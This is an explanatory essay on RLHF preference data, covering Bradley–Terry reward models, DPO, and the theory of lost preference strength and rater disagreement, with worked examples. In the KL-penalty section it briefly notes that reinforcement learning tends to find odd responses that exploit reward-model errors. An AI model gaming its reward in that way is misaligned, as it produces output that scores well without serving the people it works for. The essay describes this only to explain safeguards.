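# What human preference comparisons leave out of reward models, and what rater agreement shows

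## How human comparisons become a reward model

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Prediction alone does not make a good assistant, so developers train the model further on examples of good answers and on judgments of quality. A computer can check the answers to some tasks, but for many others, such as writing a poem or giving advice, nobody can write down a rule that gives the right mark. For these tasks, developers ask people which of several answers is better and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. The reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a number. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that get high numbers. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where reinforcement learning means training by trial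 and reward.

A prompt is the text a user gives the language model, and a response is the text the model returns. A rater is a person who judges responses. In a comparison, the rater picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and in a ranking, the rater puts three or more in order. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives a real example of a comparison. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the rater preferred the longer answer. Judging a pair of responses takes much less effort than writing an ideal one, which is the main practical reason for collecting comparisons.

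Suppose five raters compare answers A and B. Three slightly prefer A and two strongly prefer B, but the stored label records only that A won. Information about the raters can be lost at four points: the question they answer, the step that combines their answers into one label, the formula that turns labels into scores, and the single score that the language model is trained to raise.

### Origins of the method

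The modern form of the method comes from work on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which clip came closer to a described goal. The researchers recorded half a vote for each clip when a contractor called them equally good, and discarded the pair when a contractor said they could not compare them. With about an hour of human time, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behavior that is hard to write a reward for by hand.

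In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to summaries of Reddit posts and released 64,832 comparisons. Raters preferred summaries from the smaller model trained with comparisons to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size trained only on examples. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method to general requests, with a team of about 40 contractors. The researchers first trained a model on demonstrations the contractors had written, then fitted a reward model to rankings, then applied reinforcement learning, and this sequence became standard. Raters preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had over 100 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a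 model).

### The question put to raters

Collection starts with a prompt and several responses, usually from the model in training or a closely related one. The rating form determines what a rater can express. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which forces the rater to lean one way. Other forms offer only a choice between A and B. If the five raters get only that choice, they cannot record whether their preference is slight or strong.

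A finer scale does not guarantee that the extra detail reaches the reward model. In early work by the AI company Anthropic, raters used the eight-point scale, but the researchers reduced each answer to a winner and a loser for training. Stiennon and colleagues had raters mark, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better. Their training formula uses only the winner; they used the confidence marks to check quality and to choose among finished reward models. Confidence also differs from preference strength, since a rater can be certain that A is a little better. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on pairs reduced to "chosen" and "rejected".

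### Aggregation

When several raters judge the same pair, the developer has to decide how to use their answers. A majority vote labels A the winner of the example pair by three to two, the same label a five-to-none vote would give. A developer who had also kept the strength of each preference might count a slight one as 1 point and a strong one as 3. The three slight preferences for A would then total 3 points and the two strong preferences for B would total 6, so B would win. This scoring relies on the large assumption that "strongly" means the same thing to every rater.

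Often only one rater labels a comparison, so there is no vote to take. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison because they wanted as many comparisons as possible for their money, and they drew only 10–20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool. With a single label, the example pair goes to whichever of the five raters is free. The label favors A with probability 60% and B with probability 40%, and the record doesn't show that anyone would have disagreed. Such disagreement is not rare. The contractors of Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so two raters would have stored opposite labels on more than a quarter of the judgments.

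Stiennon and colleagues found that, on a subset of comparisons with enough shared labels, taking the most common answer of three raters raised agreement with the researchers' own choices from 72% to 77%. Voting therefore removes some variation, but the gain was measured against the researchers' judgment, and we can't tell from it whether an outvoted rater had made a mistake or held a different view.

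### The fitted formula

The reward model is itself usually a language model, with its final layer replaced by one that returns a single number. To fit it, developers need a link between scores and choices, and the usual link is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. If A has the score r_A and B the score r_B, then

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When responses A and B have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers A is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

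Take r_A = 1.5 and r_B = 0.5. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that a rater will choose A 73% of the time. The loss, which training tries to make small, is for each comparison

loss = −log σ(r_winner − r_loser).

If A is labeled the winner, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If B is labeled the winner, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and the correction to the scores is larger. Training repeats this over the whole dataset to lower the average loss. The formula uses only the gap between the scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same predictions and the same loss. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it so that answers written by their contractors scored 0 on average.

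The fitted reward gap for these five raters depends on what the developer stored. If the data include all five votes, the best-fitting gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in favor of A, because this makes σ equal to 0.6. The gap reflects the share of votes, not how strongly each rater preferred their choice. It would be the same if all five raters had identical preferences and each chose A six times in ten. The formula cannot distinguish these cases because, as Liu and colleagues point out, it assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism. Whether preference strength can be inferred from many such votes depends on further assumptions about how people choose.

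With only the majority label in the data, widening the reward gap for this pair always lowers the loss, which is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. Only the other comparisons and the limits of training keep the gap from growing. Christiano and colleagues partly guarded against this by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%.

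Rankings have a formula of their own, the Plackett–Luce model. Number the responses from best to worst, with scores r_1 to r_K. Then

P(1 over 2 over … over K) = the product, for i = 1 to K − 1, of exp(r_i) / [exp(r_i) + … + exp(r_K)].

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking of K responses as a series of choices in which the rater picks the best of all K, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If three responses score 2, 1 and 0, the rater picks the top one first with probability 0.67 and the middle one next with probability 0.73, so the whole order has a probability of about 0.49. With two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) still starts from this model, on the grounds that a ranking contains more relative information than pairs do.

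Many developers instead split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so the order A, B, C, D becomes six comparisons: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. Ouyang and colleagues asked for rankings of four to nine responses, which give 6 to 36 comparisons each. The comparisons from each ranking are not independent, because they come from one person in one sitting. When the researchers shuffled them all into the dataset separately, the reward model overfitted (it memorized the training data at the expense of new cases) after a single pass. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together solved this. Even then, first place against second and first place against ninth become labels of exactly the same form, though most people would guess that the second pair differs more in quality.

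### The single score

The last step puts the reward model to work. The language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left to itself this process tends to find odd responses that score well by exploiting errors in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. Stiennon and colleagues trained on

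R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)],

where x is the prompt, y the response, π(y|x) the probability that the model in training gives to that response, and π_start(y|x) the probability it had at the start. Averaged over responses, the log term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions lie. With β = 0.05, the value in their main runs, a response that has become ten times as likely loses about 0.12 from its score. The penalty also discourages the model from collapsing onto one kind of answer.

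Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that β log[π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)] can serve as the response's score. Developers put this score into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the language model directly on stored comparisons, without reinforcement learning.

The reward model gives each response a single score for everybody. According to Lambert, that score has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the effects of the rater's culture and the design of the rating form. If three people in five prefer response A to response B and the other two strongly object to A, the score can't record their objection. Training can also magnify a narrow lead. Rafailov and colleagues show that the exact solution of the penalized training problem multiplies each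 response's starting probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales the results, where r is the response's score and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose A and B start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.41, the gap that fits a three-to-two vote. With β = 0.05, the exact solution favors A by about 3,300 to 1. Real training stops short of the exact solution, and a larger β reduces the effect. At β = 1 the odds would be three to two, which still favors A.

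### Human comparisons in 2026

Developers now use other signals alongside human comparisons. In AI feedback, a model replaces the human rater. With a rubric, a grader, often a model, marks each response against a written list of criteria. Automatically checked rewards come from tests a computer can run, such as checking whether a program works or a mathematical answer is correct.

NVIDIA trained the reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) on human judgments from two collections, HelpSteer3 and the public voting site Arena, plus synthetic safety data. It is a generative reward model, which writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before it scores and ranks them. Its training target includes a helpfulness score for each response as well as their order, which preserves some information about degree that would be lost if only the winner were recorded. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026)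 keeps an RLHF stage with this kind of reward model, alongside a stage with automatic checks. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) has a single stage of "verifiable" rewards that covers safety and chat as well as mathematics and code. In October, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) again listed reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a training stage for both new models.

Anthropic still pays people for this work. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, says that workers on data platforms help improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, but does not separate human preferences from model-generated ones.

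*JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision in areas that a computer can't check. The two overlap, because developers can derive rubrics from comparisons. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained a model to write rubrics that favor the reports people had preferred, with human preference as the main training signal. A system that appears to run on written criteria may therefore still depend on human comparisons and miss whatever they left out. Nobody outside the companies can say how common this is. Lambert notes that many new teams use no fresh human data, and that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown.

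## What theory says about lost preference strength

A comparison records which response the rater preferred but not how strongly. The Bradley–Terry model instead estimates the distances between scores from how often raters choose one response over the other, and these distances affect which improvements get priority in reinforcement learning.

### Strength read from choice frequency

Turning the Bradley–Terry formula around gives the score gap in terms of p, the probability that a rater chooses A:

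r_A − r_B = log[p / (1 − p)].

| Score gap | Probability that the higher-scoring response wins, p | Information per comparison, p(1 − p) | Comparisons of the same pair needed for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 38 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | about 230 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | about 1,600 |

The quantity p(1 − p), called the Fisher information, measures how much information one comparison provides about the gap. Liu and colleagues show that in a reward model, Fisher information also depends on how much the features of the two responses differ. After n comparisons of the same pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1/√(n·p(1 − p)), which gives the last column.

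Large score gaps are the hardest to measure because raters rarely choose the lower-scored option. At a gap of 4, 50 independent choices all go the same way about 40% of the time, and at a gap of 6 they do so about 88% of the time. A unanimous vote is therefore compatible with both gaps, and the formula fits it best with an infinite gap. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that the worst-case error has no limit unless the analyst assumes a maximum size for the scores in advance.

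A developer can also reach a large gap in steps, by comparing A with some response C, comparing C with B, and adding the two gaps. This works well if both steps are moderate. If they are nearly certain, small errors grow. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, take a dataset in which A beats C 99% of the time and C beats B 2% of the time. Two reward models learn the second figure exactly but put the first at 99.99% and 98.01%, each about 1% off. The first model then predicts that A beats B 99.5% of the time, and the second predicts 50%. (The paper prints 96% for the first model, but its own formula gives 99.5%.)

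Efficient data collection tends to avoid lopsided pairs. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated 100 items with known values and chose pairs by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one item beats the other, dropping pairs with a nearly certain outcome. Their method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairs with a Bradley–Terry fit needed more than 17,500 to beat it. This is a sensible way to use a limited number of comparisons, but large differences in value then have to be inferred by adding up smaller ones.

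All of these figures depend on many raters judging the same pair. Usually each pair gets only one label, so nobody can observe p, as Whitfill and Slocum point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025).

### What a comparison or a ranking can hold

Information theory limits how much information each response format can carry. A comparison without ties carries at most 1 bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A five-point scale carries at most 2.3 bits and an eight-point scale at most 3. K responses can be ranked in K! orders (K × (K − 1) × … × 1), so a ranking carries at most log2(K!) bits. That is 4.6 bits for four responses and 18.5 for nine. Predictable answers carry much less information. For example, the outcome of a comparison carries about 0.13 bits at a score gap of 4.

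If the comparisons derived from these rankings of four and nine responses were independent, they could hold up to 6 and 36 bits, well above what the rankings hold. They aren't independent, because ranking A over B and B over C implies A over C. Six independent yes-or-no answers can form 64 patterns, but only 24 of them are consistent orders of four responses. The comparisons also share the rater's mistakes, so misreading one of nine responses can affect all eight comparisons that involve it.

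An analyst who counts 36 separate judgments therefore overstates the evidence, though the scores themselves need not be biased. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that fitting Bradley–Terry to every pair in a ranking estimates the same underlying scores as fitting the Plackett–Luce model to the whole ranking. The proof assumes that Plackett–Luce describes how raters choose.

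Even a perfect ranking doesn't show how much better one response is than another. The order A, B, C fits scores of 10, 9 and 0 as well as it fits 10, 1 and 0. A response's rank is only weak evidence of its quality, because it depends on which other responses the developer sampled. If nine responses are nearly identical, the one ranked ninth may be about as good as the one ranked first.

Longer lists also have diminishing returns. Shah and colleagues (2015) analyze the case where people pick the best of m items. For small m, increasing m changes the estimation error only by a constant factor and doesn't change how the error scales with the number of judgments. They also cite advice from psychology to compare no more than seven options at once, two fewer than in the longest rankings that Ouyang and colleagues collected.

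### The impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only comparisons can always find the best model. Their starting point is a preference over whole language models, which they take to be the developer's own, so disagreement between raters plays no part in the argument. They assume that this preference has four properties:

- Completeness: the developer can compare any two models.
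- Transitivity: if model 1 is at least as good as model 2, and model 2 is at least as good as model 3, then model 1 is at least as good as model 3.
- Continuity: if model 2 lies strictly between models 1 and 3, some random mixture of models 1 and 3 is exactly as good as model 2.
- Independence: mixing two models with the same third model, in the same proportion, does not reverse their order.

Under these conditions, every response to every prompt has a score, and the developer prefers the model with the higher expected score summed over prompts. The developer's preference determines these scores except for a separate constant for each prompt and one multiplier common to all prompts, so the scores for all prompts share one unit.

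The training method receives a list of comparisons, which can be any length, and a set of feasible models, meaning those that training could reach. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better one. The method must return one of the feasible models. The theorem is that no method returns the most preferred feasible model for every possible preference and every feasible set.

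The proof needs only two models that differ on two prompts. Model 1 gives the better response to the first prompt, and model 2 gives the better response to the second. Suppose two developers agree on which response is better for each prompt but weigh the prompts differently, so that one prefers model 1 overall and the other prefers model 2. Both developers produce the same comparisons, so the method returns the same model to both, and one of them gets the model they didn't prefer.

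Whitfill and Slocum illustrate this with three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous error in one medical answer, an improvement worth 100, while model B improves the style of the two other answers, worth 0.2 each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but model A is better by 99.6 overall. A developer who valued the medical correction at only 0.3 would produce the same three labels but should choose model B.

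More comparisons of this kind would not help, and neither would knowing the exact relative distances between scores within each prompt. Multiplying all the scores for one prompt by ten keeps those distances in the same proportion but changes how much that prompt counts relative to the others.

In the theorem, labels have no noise, so the better response always wins. The Bradley–Terry model uses noise to set a unit for preference strength, so a reward gap of 1 means a 73% win rate on every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum use a separate example to show that win rates can still fail to reflect preference strength. In one pair, the responses are identical except that one has an obvious spelling error. In another, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong advice. Raters choose the better response nearly 100% of the time in both pairs, so Bradley–Terry assigns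 both improvements about the same size.

The reason is easier to see in a more general form of the model, which the 2015 paper by Shah and colleagues uses:

P(A over B) = F[(w_A − w_B) / s],

where w_A and w_B are the true values of the two responses, s is the amount of noise in the judgment, and F is a rising curve such as the σ of Bradley–Terry. Only the ratio of value to noise affects the win rate. Suppose the spelling fix is worth 0.2 and raters judge it with noise of 0.04, while the safety fix is worth 100 and raters judge it with noise of 20. Both ratios are 5, and both fixes win 99.3% of the time. Shah and colleagues treat s as known, and standard reward models set it to 1 for every prompt.

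Choice frequency therefore measures how reliably raters can tell that one response is better. This reliability often rises with how much the difference matters, but it can also fall. A response with a wrong dosage that only a pharmacist would notice might lose barely more than half of its comparisons.

### Strength inferred across many comparisons

Reward models learn from many pairs together, which partly makes up for having only one label per pair. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 different pairs in which only one response gets a date right, and each pair is judged once. If the correct response wins 900 times, a network that treats these pairs as alike will learn a probability of about 0.9 that the correct response wins, which corresponds to a score gap of about 2.2.

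Kaufmann and colleagues describe several features of standard training that make this possible. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one, so training pushes the model to predict how often each response wins as well as which one wins. Neural networks tend to give similar responses similar scores, which pools evidence across pairs. And because each response has a single score, the gaps between scores add up. If A scores 1 point higher than B and B scores 1 point higher than C, then A scores 2 points higher than C.

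They also tested the idea on simulated data, where the true scores are known. They measured the correlation between the true and learned sizes of the score gaps, ignoring which response won. For an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, this correlation was clearly above zero in every setting. In one setting the simulated raters never made a mistake, so repeating a comparison would have revealed nothing about preference strength. The model must have learned it from how different comparisons fitted together.

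The simulations show that a reward model can learn something about distance from a list of winners, but they are weaker evidence about real raters because they used a small network and artificial choices. Kaufmann and colleagues themselves describe strength learned this way as indirect and potentially weak or noisy. They add that if raters compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data don't link the two sets of scores. This is the same missing shared unit as in the theorem. Pooling similar pairs also recovers only how often one response wins, so the spelling fix and the safety fix still look alike.

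### Comparisons against direct ratings

Whitfill and Slocum suggest measuring preference strength by asking raters how much they would pay to get the better response, because money has a unit that applies to every prompt. They reject ordinary rating scales because a 5 need not be five times as good as a 1. They also prove that training on accurate prices for every prompt and every pair of responses finds the best model. The proof assumes that an extra dollar always has the same value to the rater and that raters state their true prices.

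The numbers people give in practice are noisier than that. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 people in each. They randomly assigned each person either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the higher number. They then turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items got the higher number, and counted the errors.

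| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Estimating areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Guessing ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Estimating distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
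| Identifying the pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Rating relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so the error for those two tasks is how often people disagreed. Comparing was faster than scoring and had a lower error in all seven tasks, though in some the difference was only a few points. Shah and colleagues argue that comparing can do better, even though scores also give an order, because people do not compare two items by first scoring each one. Scores also vary with how generous a person is, and a person's standards can drift over time.

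Data can reveal the order of items without showing how far apart their values are, so the researchers also compared how accurately scores and comparisons estimate the values themselves. They assumed normally distributed noise, which gives the Thurstone model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry. With d items and n judgments, the expected squared error per item from scores is d·s²/n, where s is now the noise in one score. The error from comparisons is also proportional to d/n, but with a different noise level and constant. Which format is more accurate therefore depends on the noise in a single judgment, and collecting more data doesn't change which one that is.

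The theorem's bounds are too loose to show which format gives the smaller error in a particular case. Even under the most favorable conditions, the upper bound on the error from comparisons is about 400,000 times the lower bound, and the gap grows as the values spread out. Shah and colleagues recommend a small pilot to measure the noise in both formats.

On three tasks with known answers, they repeatedly drew five people from each group and estimated the values. Comparisons gave a smaller squared error than scores for distances between cities (0.168 against 0.330) and for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). Scores were slightly ahead for spelling mistakes (0.350 against 0.358), but that difference was far smaller than the variation between draws. So comparisons can recover distances better than scores do, even though each comparison holds at most one bit.

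Preference data does not meet two conditions of this test. First, the researchers rescaled every set of estimates to run from −1 to 1, which treats the range of values as known. A developer who wants to weigh a medical prompt against a style prompt does not know the range for either. Second, the comparisons linked all the items in a task to one another, as the theory requires. In a preference dataset, raters compare responses only to the same prompt, so only the reward model's generalization connects one prompt to another.

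Weak links between groups of items also increase the worst-case error. In the 2015 paper, Shah and colleagues consider two groups connected by a single pair, where this error grows at least with the cube of the number of items, compared with the square for a well-connected set. Both results can hold because comparisons may be the better instrument within a connected set of responses and still leave open how much one prompt should count against another.

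Developers can also ask raters whether a preference is strong or weak instead of asking for an exact value. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) notes that people find it hard to report exact values but easier to give these labels, and that many datasets already include such labels. It treats a preference as strong when the difference in value exceeds a fixed threshold. The labels then give some information about the size of that difference, provided that raters use roughly the same threshold on every prompt.

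### From worst cases to training runs

The impossibility theorem shows that no method always succeeds. A single failing case is enough to prove this, so the theorem gives no estimate of how often ordinary training picks the wrong model or how much worse that model is.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews bounds on the size of the loss. The loss is measured by distortion, which is the best achievable average value divided by the average value a method achieves, in the worst case that fits the comparisons. A distortion of 1 means no loss. The results concern a single prompt and an average over raters who may differ. Each rater's values lie between 0 and 1, and a rater chooses A over B with probability σ(η × difference in value), so choices follow values more closely when η is larger. For large η, standard reward learning without the KL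 penalty has a distortion of at least about η and at most of the order of η². With one comparison per rater, no method can guarantee a distortion below about η/2.

Comparisons thus support an approximate guarantee even when they can't identify the best response. The guarantee weakens as raters become more consistent, because when they almost always choose the same response, their choices reveal little about how much better it is. But the guarantee describes the worst case, and a typical dataset may be far from that case.

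In a typical run, the damage from losing preference strength depends partly on how often training has to give up quality on one prompt to gain it on another. If some feasible model is best on every prompt, comparisons are enough to identify it. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that 27% had a higher loss than at the start, which they read as evidence of such trade-offs. This is suggestive, but an example's loss can also rise because its label is wrong or the model has overfitted.

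The damage also depends on how often the model with more wins is the less valuable one. In a small experiment, Whitfill and Slocum asked people to choose between two models that differed on only three prompts. DPO trained on comparisons alone favored the model the person preferred in 83% of 401 cases, against 90% for a version trained on stated prices, so comparisons alone were usually enough on that test. Three prompts are too few to show whether the errors would cancel out or build up over the many thousands of prompts in a real training run.

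## What theory says about lost disagreement

Suppose many raters compare responses A and B. Each gives one anonymous label, the form has no tie option, and half the labels favor A. At least three very different groups could produce this result:

- Every rater is unsure and would choose A about half the time over many repeats.
- Half the raters would always choose A, and the other half would always choose B.
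- No rater has a preference, and each picks at random because the form requires an answer.

A developer would want to treat these groups differently. The variation in the first is noise. For the second, the developer may need to give different users different responses, and the third suggests that raters needed a way to abstain.

### What anonymous labels reveal

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no method can reliably tell these groups apart using anonymous two-way labels, however many labels it has. In their model, each rater has a stable type, which sets the chances that the rater prefers A, prefers B or has no strict preference. Having no strict preference covers ties, refusals and pairs that the rater finds impossible to compare. If the form has no option for this, the rater picks A or B with equal probability.

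Three quantities describe a comparison: the share of labels for A (p), how often raters have no strict preference (α), and the amount of persistent disagreement (τ). A choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and each rater's choices are averaged over many imagined repeats of the comparison. τ is the variance of these averages across raters. It is 0 if all raters have the same average, and 1 if half the raters always choose A and the other half always choose B.

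The labels determine p but leave a range of values for α and τ, all of which fit equally well:

α ≤ 1 − |2p − 1| and τ ≤ 1 − α − (2p − 1)².

With a 60% majority for A, like the three-to-two vote among the five raters, α can be anything from 0 to 0.8. If α is 0, τ can be anything from 0 to 0.96. A group with this vote could therefore have no persistent disagreement or almost the maximum possible. The range is narrower for more lopsided votes, and with 95% for A, τ can't exceed 0.19.

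It is optimistic to assume that raters without a preference choose as if by flipping a fair coin. If they tended to pick the first response on the screen, even p would no longer measure the balance of real preferences.

### Disagreement between raters and within a rater

Asking the same rater twice supplies some of the missing information. Let rater i choose A with probability p_i, and let p be the average over raters. Two different raters disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). One rater who answers twice gives conflicting answers with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i), and the average of this over raters is 2(p − average of p_i²). Subtracting the second rate from the first gives

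disagreement between raters − disagreement within raters = 2(average of p_i² − p²) = 2 Var(p_i) = τ/2.

The last step holds because a rater's average on the ±1 scale is 2p_i − 1, which has four times the variance of p_i. Saravanan and colleagues state the result as an exact identity, which separates one of the three groups from the other two.

| Group | Disagreement between raters | Disagreement within raters | τ | Share who would abstain if they could |
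|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater is unsure | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| Two certain camps | 50% | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 0 | 100% |

Having raters repeat comparisons identifies the two camps but doesn't distinguish unsure raters from indifferent ones. An abstain option identifies the indifferent raters but doesn't distinguish unsure raters from two camps, so a developer needs both methods to tell all three cases apart. Real groups will often fall between these cases. If half the raters choose A 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time, two randomly chosen raters disagree 50% of the time, a rater's repeated choices differ 32% of the time, and τ is 0.36.

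The identity assumes that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on the first, apart from the rater's stable type. A rater who remembers the first answer and repeats it will seem more consistent than they are, and the calculation will overstate τ. Memory can inflate measured test–retest rates in the same way. Preference strength doesn't affect τ either, so if each of two camps always makes the same choice, τ = 1 whether they care a little or a great deal. Saravanan and colleagues add that persistent disagreement isn't always a difference in values that a developer should respect. A rater could, for example, misread the instructions in the same way every time.

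Measuring τ for a single comparison takes a lot of data. Suppose a developer wants to classify one comparison correctly with 95% probability, and its τ and α each lie 0.1 from the cut-offs. The paper's formula then gives a sufficient sample of about 61,000 single labels, 15,000 repeated pairs of labels and 960 labels from a form with an abstain option. Easier cases need far fewer, but developers often collect only one label per pair. Estimating the average τ over a dataset takes much less data, because the identity also holds for averages. A developer can have two raters judge each pair in a sample, ask one of them again later, and subtract one disagreement rate from the other.

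### The order that a single reward model learns

Developers usually pool all the labels and fit one reward model. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or instructions. In a public Anthropic dataset, raters judged some comparisons on helpfulness and others on harmlessness, so two labels can conflict even if the raters have the same values.

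They illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families. Most users would rather see other content than information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, while low-income students lose advice they depend on.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to such mixed data puts responses in the order of their Borda count. This is the share of comparisons that a response wins against alternatives drawn from a given pool. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, a small change in any response's score no longer lowers the loss, which requires for every response y that

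average over z of σ(r_y − r_z) = average over z of P(y over z),

where z is an alternative drawn from the pool. The right side is the Borda count of y. The left side rises whenever r_y rises, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

This holds for every dataset that meets the theorem's conditions, not only in the worst case. But the conditions are idealized, because they require unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for each response. A real reward model computes all scores with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that such a restriction can make a model score one response below another even when every rater prefers the first.

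If developers replace the votes on each pair with a majority label before fitting the reward model, the model follows the Copeland rule instead. This rule counts how many head-to-head majority votes a response wins, so a 51% win counts as much as a 99% win.

### A worked example with three summaries

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) extends the Borda result to DPO and shows how the Borda order can differ from the order of average value. In its example, three equally common types of rater judge a short, a medium and a long summary.

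| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to raters who want long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Value to raters who want short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to raters who slightly prefer medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Win rate against the other two | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

If each rater chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the first and third types pick medium over short with probability σ(1), or 0.73, and the second type does so with probability σ(−3), or 0.05. On average, medium beats short 50.3% of the time, and by symmetry it beats long equally often. The medium summary therefore gets the highest score even though it has the lowest average value.

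The fitted score for a medium summary is only about 0.013 higher than for a short one. At β = 0.05, the exact solution of the penalized training problem would therefore make the medium summary only 1.3 times as likely as the short one, assuming the two start out equally likely. Training on the average values would instead favor short over medium by about 790 to 1. More consistent raters would widen the difference between these results. If they always chose the summary they valued more, medium would win two-thirds of its comparisons with each of the others, and training on the fitted scores would favor it by about a million to 1.

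Whether this is a mistake depends on the goal. A medium summary has some value to every rater, while a short one has none for two-thirds of them. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favoring broadly acceptable responses over polarizing ones, and report the standard criticism that it rewards blandness. Shirali and colleagues argue for using the average of raters' values. A rater's choices reveal those values only up to an added constant. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of raters' values gives an order that doesn't depend on these constants. Maximizing the value to the worst-off group gives an order that does depend on them. They add that choosing the goal is a social and policy question as well as a technical one.

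### How the pool of alternatives changes the winner

The choice of which responses to compare can change the winner under the Borda count. Another example from Shirali and colleagues has two equally common types of rater and three responses, here called X, Y and Z. The first type values them at 6, 1 and 4, and the second at 3, 9 and 4. Y has the highest average value at 5, compared with 4.5 for X and 4 for Z.

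Y beats X with 50.2% of the votes. But X wins 57.5% of its comparisons with Z, while Y wins only 52.0%, so comparisons with Z help X more. If X and Y are equally common in the pool, raising the share of Z from 2% to 4% moves the top score from Y to X. When all three are equally common, X wins 53.6% of its comparisons with the others and Y wins 51.1%. More data would not put Y back on top, because the calculation already assumes unlimited comparisons. Noisier raters would, if each value difference had half as much effect on their choices.

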